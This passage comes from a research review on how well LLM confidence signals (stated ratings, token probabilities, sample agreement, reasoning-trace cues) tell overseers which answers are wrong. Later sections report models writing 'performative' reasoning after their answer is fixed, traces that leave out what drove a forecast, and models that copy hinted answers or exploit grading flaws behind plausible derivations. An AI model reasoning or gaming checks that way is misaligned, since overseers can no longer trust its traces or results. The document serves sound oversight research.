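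Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence rating from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies about film reviews under one wording of the question, although other wordings usually worked. An average over wordings would have hidden this failure, and an ECE computed only from the readable replies might not represent the rest. Overconfidence in the same audit depended heavily on the task. On MMLU-Pro, where the five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. On four easier sets, neither stated nor token confidence had a consistently lower ECE.

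### Ties and the choice of winner

The rule for handling tied confidence ratings can change a signal's score even when the ratings themselves stay the same. One way to score a signal is to withhold the least confident answers, a few more at a time, and plot the accuracy of the rest. Better signals give a larger area under this curve. When many answers share a rating, the curve has only one point per distinct rating, and the experimenter has to decide how to fill the gaps.

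Drawing a straight line between points can credit a signal with accuracy that no threshold achieves. Suppose 80% of answers share the top rating and 85% of those are right. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when no answers remain. A straight line to that end point averages 92.5% over the last stretch, even though all the answers there have the same rating. A stepwise curve stays at 85% over that stretch.

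Merdjanovska and colleagues applied both rules to the same answers from Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks.

| Signal | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Stated confidence scores higher than token confidence with straight lines and by AUROC, but lower with steps. Agreement drops from first place to last. With only four samples, agreement has very few possible scores, which may also help explain why it did so much worse here than in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, which drew ten samples and used different tasks.

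Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepwise rule. It is slightly harsh, because an overseer with time to check only some of the tied answers could pick among them at random. Kim and Kang calculate the expected result of this random choice, which seems the fairest way to score a signal with many ties.

### Agreement between signals in 30 models

Other audits check whether stated confidence follows the model's own probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual answers was 0.135.

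The two signals correlated much more strongly, at 0.48, when each was averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt. Most of that correlation arose because chat models scored higher on both signals than base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Among chat models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero. A correlation between averages is of little help to an overseer deciding about a single answer.

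Chat models' stated confidence also had a higher ECE than base models' (0.287 against 0.191). Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the confidence ratings and weakened their link to the option probabilities. Asking for a rating did not change accuracy and had little effect on the option probabilities.

A weak correlation between the two signals does not show which one is inaccurate. The signals can also correlate well because they share an error. This may have happened on a task about humorous misspellings of names, where the signals correlated well but the models did badly, perhaps because both signals depended on how familiar a name looked.

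Most people never ask a model to rate its confidence and rely on whether the answer sounds sure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well unprompted hedging indicates that an answer is wrong. Models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, so a hedge is a reasonable cue to check. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

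### Measured metacognitive efficiency

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, adjusted for the difficulty of the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied it to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The measure requires tasks with two possible answers, so the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model made at least 10,000 judgements per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

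The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All were reliably below 1, so the ratings had lost some of the information behind the choices.

The correction sometimes reversed a comparison. DeepSeek's ratings had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral's did on speech and writing, but a lower ratio, because DeepSeek had the easier task and made less use of its evidence. The ratio is better for studying how well models assess themselves. An overseer who has to sort answers to a particular kind of question needs the AUROC, which measures how well the ratings sort those answers, whatever the reason.

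The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ does not work well for open questions, which lack two answer options. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) explains that some researchers get around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the options. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation mostly reflects the shapes of the confidence distributions. Dai and Wang used a version of this method for their rating scales, so their ratios are not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean.

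Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence signal removes:

$$\text{normalised information} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the right and wrong grades, and $I$ is the information that confidence provides about them. A score of 0 means confidence is uninformative. For token confidence on TriviaQA, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30. All four scored lowest on science and technology, so an overseer who had tested a signal only on general trivia might overestimate how informative it is on those topics.

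This measure ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC did and predicted how much each would gain from abstaining. When the base version of Llama 3 8B withheld the less confident half of its answers, its accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Gemma was the most accurate model before abstaining, but its confidence was the least informative.

### Errors in the grading

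Any measure of whether confidence tracks correctness depends on accurate grading of the answers. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least. The automatic grader compared each answer with a list of accepted strings and often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. Because some models wrote longer answers than others, it rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

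With a better grader, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its normalised information fell from first to third among the four models. Accuracy and informative confidence were no longer inversely related. The new grader still made errors, as about 18% of the answers it rejected were right.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a more extreme case. When the prompt asked for reasoning, a grader that read only the first character of each reply gave five models an average accuracy of 14% on school science questions, because the replies began with words like "The" and "First" instead of an option letter. Making each model finish its existing reasoning with a single letter raised the average to 81%.

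Grading rules can also favour one signal over another. When Kim and Kang switched to a stricter rule, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points while the confidence scores stayed the same. With prompts containing only the question, token confidence was mostly too low and stated confidence too high, so lower accuracy improved the calibration of token confidence and worsened that of stated confidence. The difference in ECE shifted by 0.18 in favour of token confidence.

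A related mistake is to compute the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. This mistake raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.757 to 0.783 under the original prompt. No overseer could reproduce that result, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

### What a fair comparison has to report

An audit can establish that one signal ranks a given set of answers better than another under a stated procedure. It cannot show what either signal represents. Inconsistent ratings, for example, could come from a single estimate that the models express badly or from several separate judgements, and changing the question's format does not distinguish the two. To make the ranking itself worth trusting, a comparison of stated and token confidence should report:

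- the prompt that produced the answers, and the full text before each answer when the experimenter read its token probabilities;
- the rule for combining tokens and, for option letters, whether it divides by the total for all valid letters;
- the exact request for stated confidence, its scale, the share of ratings at each common value and the share of unreadable replies;
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer;
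- the grading rule, with its error rate against human graders for each model;
- a ranking measure such as the AUROC alongside the ECE, with the treatment of ties and any recalibration;
- a confidence interval for the difference between the signals on the same answers.

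## Experiments that vary how much the model reasons before answering

Most of the audited models answered immediately or after very little reasoning. A long reasoning trace makes the tokens of the final answer nearly certain, whether or not the answer is right, and often makes stated confidence more informative. This may be why token confidence no longer clearly outperformed stated confidence in the reasoning models Kumaran tested.

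### Token confidence after a trace

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. Right answers had less room to rise because their probabilities started closer to 1, but the gap between right and wrong answers, which an overseer relies on, still shrank.

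Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, ran a fuller test on models that accept images. They compared four models with and without a prompt to think step by step, and compared one of the four with a version trained to reason. To score a signal, they withheld the least confident answers first and compared the drop in the error rate with the drop that a perfect ranking would give. This measure, called the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for a chance ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without reasoning and then with it.

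| Questions | Accuracy | Token confidence | Probability of "yes, correct" | Agreement across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

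Token confidence was worse at ranking answers after reasoning in all 20 combinations of model and question set, including those where accuracy rose. The version trained to reason answered 80% of the MathVista questions correctly, but its token confidence scored 0.01 on them, no better than chance. Agreement improved in 15 of the 20 combinations. The other five were all on the pet photographs, which are an exception to the paper's description of agreement as robust.

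A little probability theory explains why agreement can survive when token confidence does not. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and the traces $r$ that a model might write,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

Suppose 60% of the possible traces about the warfarin question end in cephalexin and 40% in ciprofloxacin, and each trace makes its own conclusion 99% likely. Token confidence is then 0.99 whichever trace the model writes, because it measures only how likely the answer is given that trace. Agreement across many runs is about 0.6. The uncertainty is now in which trace the model writes rather than in the answer that follows, so only repeated sampling detects it. When the model answers without a trace, ten samples give little more than a rough estimate of the token probabilities, which is consistent with agreement's weaker scores there.

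### Masking the answer and asking again

Welch and colleagues call the effect implicit answer conditioning, meaning that the trace converges on a conclusion, which then makes the answer's tokens easy to predict. They tracked it in Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista by measuring the probability of the model's final answer at successive points in its traces and subtracting the probability of the same answer without a trace. The difference grew at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

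A rise in confidence worsens the ranking of answers only if it varies between answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. Repetition of the final answer seems to be one such reason. The more often a trace mentioned the final answer, the higher the token confidence, even among wrong answers. Trace length doesn't explain this, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

For the 3,900 OK-VQA cases in which the trace contained the final answer, the team then masked every mention of that answer in the trace and scored the same answer again. The rejection ratio had been 0.50 without a trace and 0.14 with one. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without a trace. The working can determine a numerical answer before the number appears,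 so masking the number leaves most of the trace's effect in place.

The effect was most extreme when a model answered the same questions repeatedly. Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned through and answered 200 MathVista questions, then did so again for several more rounds with all its earlier traces and answers still in the conversation. The researchers tracked the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, which is zero when the model is certain. The sum was clearly below zero in the first round, then rose close to zero and stayed there, although the paper reports that the model did not become more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues had found a milder effect when Gemma could see its earlier answer. An overseer who asks a model to "check again" in the same conversation should therefore ignore any rise in token confidence.

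Calibration also got worse. Token confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of three signals in 13 of 16 combinations without reasoning, but agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 when the model reasoned first.

### Stated confidence when reasoning is forced

Reasoning affects stated confidence differently. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions on facts and mathematics. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the trace at a set number of tokens and appending "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

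With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it reached about 0.80, mostly because average confidence in wrong answers fell to around 80% while confidence in right ones stayed near 95%. Some of this gain could come from changes in the answers, since accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%. The factual questions are a cleaner test because about 220 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

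Podolak and Verma compared this stated confidence with semantic entropy, which is related to sampling agreement and measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. Ten short answers without reasoning used about as many tokens as one 220-token trace. On facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89, only slightly better than stated confidence. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence, but only 25% of the answers it was applied to were right, compared with 56% of the answers given with stated confidence.

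The researchers also tested where the rating comes from. They gave the trace alone to GPT-4o-mini, had it predict the final answer, and used the spread of its predictions as a confidence score. For traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence to report, and that its rating only summarises the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

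The reader result shows that a long trace contains enough information to match DeepSeek's rating, but not that the rating came from that information. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they agreed on many answers but were far from interchangeable. GPT-4o-mini may also have recognised some wrong answers from its own knowledge. A poor rating without reasoning shows only that the model did not state the hidden estimate, which the network might still contain.

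### Reasoning models and the role of alternatives

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model wrote a chain of thought before choosing one of ten confidence levels, so the experiment compares two kinds of reasoning trace. The reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this improvement, because on the factual questions of NonambigQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the chat version (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

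The count is slightly uncertain because the published tables give QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3 identical scores, to three decimals, on every question set. Two different models are very unlikely to produce that, so one set of results is probably a copying error. Without the Qwen3 comparison, the count is 27 of 30, which supports the same conclusion. However, Qwen3 was the only model the team could test with and without long reasoning on the same weights.

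Two other experiments also suggest that the trace helps stated confidence track correctness. When the researchers stopped the traces at successive tenths of their length, the reasoning models' stated confidence generally tracked correctness better as the trace went on, while the chat models' showed no consistent trend. Chat models' stated confidence also improved when the prompt included three examples of a reasoning model's traces. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 without further training.

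To find out which part of the reasoning trace matters, the team had GPT-4.1 edit traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which then gave its answer and confidence based on the edited traces.

| Trace | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without its passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
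| Without hedging words | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. The table supports this for calibration, since removing the alternatives left the ECE about as bad as having no trace. The evidence is weaker for discrimination, because a trace without alternatives kept about half of the gain in AUROC on TriviaQA and more than four-fifths of it on NonambigQA. Considering other answers seems mainly to lower confidence that was too high, while something else in the trace accounts for much of the improvement in separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The edit also made the trace one-sided by keeping only what supported the final answer, and a one-sided argument might raise any reader's confidence.

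Removing the hedging words improved discrimination. The model then gave nearly all its TriviaQA answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and which of the two it gave tracked correctness well.

### A forecaster whose confidence barely depends on its trace

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found a model that apparently can state a useful confidence without a reasoning trace, whereas *Read Your Own Mind* and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* both suggest that a model needs one. The model, Eternis-Forecaster, is a version of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events. The team ran the 32-billion-parameter version on each question ten times with free reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning block inserted, so that it had to answer immediately.

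The forced answer matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two further sets. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions. Average stated confidence per question was almost the same in both conditions, with rank correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78 across the three sets. Averaging over ten runs reduces random variation, so single ratings would correlate less closely. On the third of test questions where reasoning led to a different answer, the model often stated similar confidence in both answers. That fits Kim and Kang's suspicion that stated confidence depends more on the question than on the answer.

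Reasoning did change token confidence, raising the probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of questions. But it corrected only 4% of the wrong forced answers and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time. This is the saturation that Welch and colleagues described, here in a text model.

Token probabilities were more useful before the reasoning began. The researchers took the eight most probable forced answers and computed the entropy of their probabilities, which is low when one answer dominates. They then divided the questions into thirds.

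| Spread of the forced answers | Accuracy if forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A simple classifier built on this spread and related measures determined when the model could skip its reasoning. It cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% and changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. A version that relied on stated confidence did worse.

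The study also tested Podolak and Verma's claim about hidden estimates, though in a different model. Before the 8-billion-parameter forecaster had written any of its trace, a probe on its activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe near the end of the reasoning and the model's stated confidence both had an AUROC of around 0.76 as well, but the probe had about half the ECE (0.044 against 0.093). At least this model, then, encodes information about correctness that does not depend on writing out alternatives.

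The traces also left out some of what moved the forecasts. Most prompts contained several news articles, which the researchers removed one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. Word overlap is a crude measure of a change in reasoning, but a reader model working from these traces would probably have missed some of what affected the forecaster's confidence. Planted evidence was much easier to spot. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, the model adopted its claim and cited it on 81% of questions.

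### Possible reasons for the disagreement

One possible explanation is that forecasting prompts usually include news articles. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when those articles contained the answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they did not, so a model could base its confidence on whether the answer is there, without reasoning. Trivia questions come without articles, so candidate answers first appear in the reasoning trace. But one of the extra forecasting sets apparently had no articles either, and the correlation between forced and free confidence was still 0.87 there. The difference also can't be explained by reasoning being useless for forecasting, because it added almost nothing to accuracy on Podolak and Verma's factual questions either.

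The type of question does matter in other settings. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) examined tasks where a model has to find as many correct solutions as it can. As the tasks got harder, models that wrote long traces became less confident, while those that wrote short traces stayed confident even as they missed more of the solutions.

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence afterwards. Before reasoning, confidence estimates the probability that the model will answer question $x$ correctly, $P(\text{correct}\mid x)$. Once the model has written a trace $r$, it estimates the probability that the particular answer reached is correct, $P(\text{correct}\mid x,r)$. If both estimates are accurate, the second averages out to the first over all the traces the model might write. They differ most when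 some traces succeed and others fail, as in hard mathematics, and should be almost equal when nearly every trace leads to the same answer. This accounts for part of the forecaster's stability, but not for DeepSeek's poor ratings on factual questions before it reasoned.

Training seems the better explanation for that difference. The forecasting prompts specify that the model's reward depends on the Brier score of its stated probability, which rewards a good estimate whether or not the model needs a trace to produce it. Two GLM models in the same study provide some indirect support. The researchers trained probes for these models but left the models unchanged. Their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69, about a tenth below their probes, whereas the trained forecaster's stated confidence matched its probe. Forecasting training may have taught the model to state an estimate that other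 models also contain. However, the comparison involves different models and different versions of the articles, and the researchers ran forced answering only on the trained forecaster. Running it on the original Qwen3 would test the explanation directly.

Exploring alternatives could also be part of the explanation. The forecaster's traces rarely overturned its first answer, as one would expect if they mostly argued for it, but nobody counted the alternatives in them, so this remains a guess. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with example traces does show that a different style of reasoning can improve stated confidence without changing the model. Training and exploration could both matter, because a model that hasn't learned to state a good estimate directly may need to write out its doubts first.

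### Reasoning for longer than usual

These results don't imply that more reasoning is always better. When Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait" to traces that had already ended, calibration did not reliably improve. Podolak and Verma saw large gains with the same method, but most of the improvement came from going from no reasoning to the first few hundred tokens.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA's graduate-level questions, high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, accuracy hardly rose and the ECE got worse.

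The team also looked at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by about 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so more effort made both models more confident in these wrong answers. Confidence in right answers may have risen just as much. If so, stated confidence would be less well calibrated, but an overseer could still use it to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

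Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration improves with reasoning and then deteriorates as the model commits to an early mistake. The idea is plausible, but their evidence is very weak. They used 47 trick questions and could score only 42% of the responses. Uncertain responses may have been harder to score, which would make the models look more confident than they were. They tested only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, at more than one level of reasoning, and its calibration error (ECE) was lowest at the heaviest level, the reverse of what the title suggests.

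The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For answers without reasoning, the paper gives an ECE of 0.044 and a gap of 0.493 between average confidence and accuracy. That is impossible under its own definitions, because errors in different bins can cancel in the overall gap but not in the ECE:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \big|\overline{\text{acc}}-\overline{\text{conf}}\big|$$

All five rows of results break this rule, so the ECE values cannot support a claim about drift in either direction.

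### A second pass over the trace

An overseer can have a model criticise the reasoning instead of extending it. Mei and colleagues gave a model's trace and answer to a fresh session and asked for a new confidence rating, but did not let it change the answer. They used one neutral prompt and two that told the model to identify flaws in the trace, one of which hid the original rating. When a model's own trace was unavailable, they told it to write its reasoning in its reply, so the method also works with closed models.

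In one example, a reasoning model gives 1961 as the year Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra, with 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969. On the second pass, the model writes that the trace relies on rough biographical guesses and lowers its confidence to 20%.

On average across three models, the neutral prompt slightly raised the ECE and the two critical prompts lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. But calibration improved only for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. It got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was initially the best calibrated, and the share of Claude's ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

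Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because a request to find flaws may lower confidence in every answer, which alone reduces the ECE of an overconfident model. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each rating could do the same without a second pass and without identifying any errors. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but no AUROC, so their results don't show whether the second pass lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

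## Studies of the confidence shown in reasoning traces

An overseer can also look for confidence in the reasoning trace. Most kinds of trace confidence give some information about whether the answer is correct. But wrong answers also tend to follow longer traces, and an overseer can measure length just by counting tokens.

### A rating given before the answer

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested what eight models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training. Half of the 200 questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. In the follow-up version, the model had already answered a question, such as who directed a film. The user then mentioned a source that named someone else, and asked the model to think step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and give a final answer, in that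 order. An own-knowledge version showed the same false claim but told the model to rely on what it knew, and a document-only version told it to use only the document.

In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim in either the follow-up version or the own-knowledge version but rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from both traces and measured the similarity of the rest with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector. The reasoning changed little when the answer flipped. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs of traces that reached the same answer and 0.140 for traces about different questions.

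On obscure facts, models gave slightly higher ratings if they had answered the question correctly before seeing the document (r = 0.134). This correlation explains about 2% of the variation in the ratings. It would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58 if the ratings were normally distributed and the models had known half the facts. Jeripity Venkata concludes that an overseer should monitor the confidence a model expresses, not its arguments.

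### Whether to monitor the rating or the argument

The similarity scores are weak evidence that reading the argument doesn't help. Two texts about the same person will have similar embeddings whatever they conclude, and the phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed are among those most likely to differ. In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considers the false claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki is a politician. Both traces list the same facts about Seki. In one, Claude then suggests that a politician may share the name, and accepts the claim. In the other, it says that the claim doesn't fit what it knows. A reader could easily tell the traces apart, yet their similarity was 0.916. Claude's rating was 4 in both cases, so only the argument revealed its decision in this example.

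The argument in the trace also nearly always led to the answer the model gave. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,263 responses that accepted the false claim and confirmed only one in which the trace had concluded that the document was wrong. Arguments contain claims that an overseer can check. For example, Llama 4 Maverick defended one false answer by inventing a Nebraska village called The Hague, and an overseer could not have discovered this from a rating from 1 to 5.

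The small number of flipped pairs also limits the finding. There were 71 across the eight models, with between 3 and 13 from each. GPT-4o, with 12, was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed more when its answer flipped. The samples for the other seven are too small to show that their reasoning stayed the same.

The ratings, however, may be more useful than the correlation of 0.134 suggests. That figure relates the ratings to what the model knew beforehand, whereas an overseer cares about the final answer. The document was always wrong, so accepting its claim was an error. On obscure facts, in the follow-up and own-knowledge versions combined, ratings correlated with acceptance at −0.73 for GPT-4o and −0.59 for Claude, so a low rating was a good warning that the model was about to accept a false claim.

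These correlations leave out responses that matched neither the right answer nor the false one. In the follow-up version, these made up 22% to 51% of each model's answers on obscure facts, and consisted of hedges, new mistakes and unreadable replies, among others. When Jeripity Venkata included them, their average rating was 3.70, between 2.98 for accepted claims and 4.42 for rejected ones. Leaving out this large middle group makes the ratings look better at separating answers than they would be in use. The rating also comes after the reasoning, so it may only summarise a decision already clear from the reasoning.

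Across all three versions, six models had correlations between −0.16 and −0.23, while Claude's were close to zero with or without extended thinking. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to a reversal in the own-knowledge version, where Claude often accepted the false claim with high confidence. But the paper gives no separate correlation for each version, and Claude's −0.59 on obscure facts already includes the own-knowledge version. The document-only version may explain much of the difference, because models accepted the claim about 98% of the time, as instructed, and their ratings expressed confidence in the document. GPT-4o's correlation weakened almost as much as Claude's, from −0.73 to −0.23. A reversal on famous facts is still possible. Either way, a single confidence threshold cannot work across the versions, because the ratings mean different things under different instructions.

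The evidence supports reading the rating along with the argument. It doesn't justify ignoring the argument, because the study never had people or models predict errors from either one.

### When the answer becomes fixed

The probability of a model's answer is a more direct measure of its confidence during a trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from three open-weight models after every sentence, forced the model to answer at each cut and recorded that answer's probability. The questions covered mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

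Confidence usually jumped rather than rising gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The team calls that sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that sentence, the models often expressed doubt or rechecked their work, but the answer's probability barely changed.

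To test whether the later text matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In one condition, they cut the trace off at the boundary and changed numbers in the text that remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answer unchanged, corruption after it |
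|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, though the comparison is somewhat uneven. Corrupting the later text left the decisive reasoning intact, but when the earlier text was corrupted, nothing later could correct the errors. Heavy corruption after the boundary still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text has some effect.

Many traces also passed through other answers before the boundary, and these had an average probability of 0.69. An overseer who checks the answer's probability only once, halfway through a trace, may therefore see a fairly high probability for an answer that the model later abandons.

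*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that how early a model's final answer could be identified during its reasoning depended on how hard the questions were. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on partial traces, using a probe on the model's activations, forcing the model to answer, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text. On MMLU, where many questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answer usually matched the final answer from the start, well before Gemini could identify it from the text. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods rose together over R1's traces.

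They call the first pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model writes as if it were still deciding after its answer has settled. When R1 answered a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its performance and used 68% fewer tokens. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso likewise found in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that probes could often predict an instruction-tuned model's answer before its trace began.

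Scalena and colleagues instead found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. The two studies may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of questions. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model had internally committed to the correct answer and whether its written trace had reached that answer. They counted a model as committed when the probability of the correct answer's token, decoded from its activations, exceeded 0.3, and a trace as having reached the answer once the answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9%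 of steps on average. The team's detectors classified 58.0% of the mismatches they flagged as steps where the text continued but the answer's probability barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps hardly affected accuracy, while replacing other steps reduced it more.

The average of 61.9% hides an odd split between models on MMLU-Pro. Four models matched on about 90% of steps and the other five on 13% to 25%. Qwen2.5 was in the high group at 7 and 32 billion parameters but in the low group at 14 billion. The split probably has more to do with how matches were measured than with how the models reason. Both measures also track only the correct answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, neither measure registers anything and every step counts as a match. The result therefore provides little evidence about early commitment to wrong answers, which is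 what an overseer most needs to detect.

A mismatch between a model's internal commitment and its text is not a sign that the answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 98.3% of the planning questions in ProsQA correctly, though the two matched on only 32.9% of steps.

Early certainty can be a sign that a model took a shortcut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied cases where a model copies an answer supplied in a hint or exploits a flaw in the grading, then writes a plausible derivation. Small Qwen models became certain earlier when they took such shortcuts. A score based on how concentrated the possible answers were at each step detected shortcuts with AUROCs from 0.64 to about 0.9. These figures apply to detecting shortcuts, not wrong answers, and in the hint experiments the shortcut answers were correct by definition. A model can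 also be certain early because the question is easy, so an overseer would need some other reason to suspect a shortcut.

### What late doubt is worth

If the answer is already fixed, a late "wait" is weak evidence that the model is still checking it, though the hesitation could show that the model is less sure than usual. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU traces. They separated the 215 traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout from the other 307.

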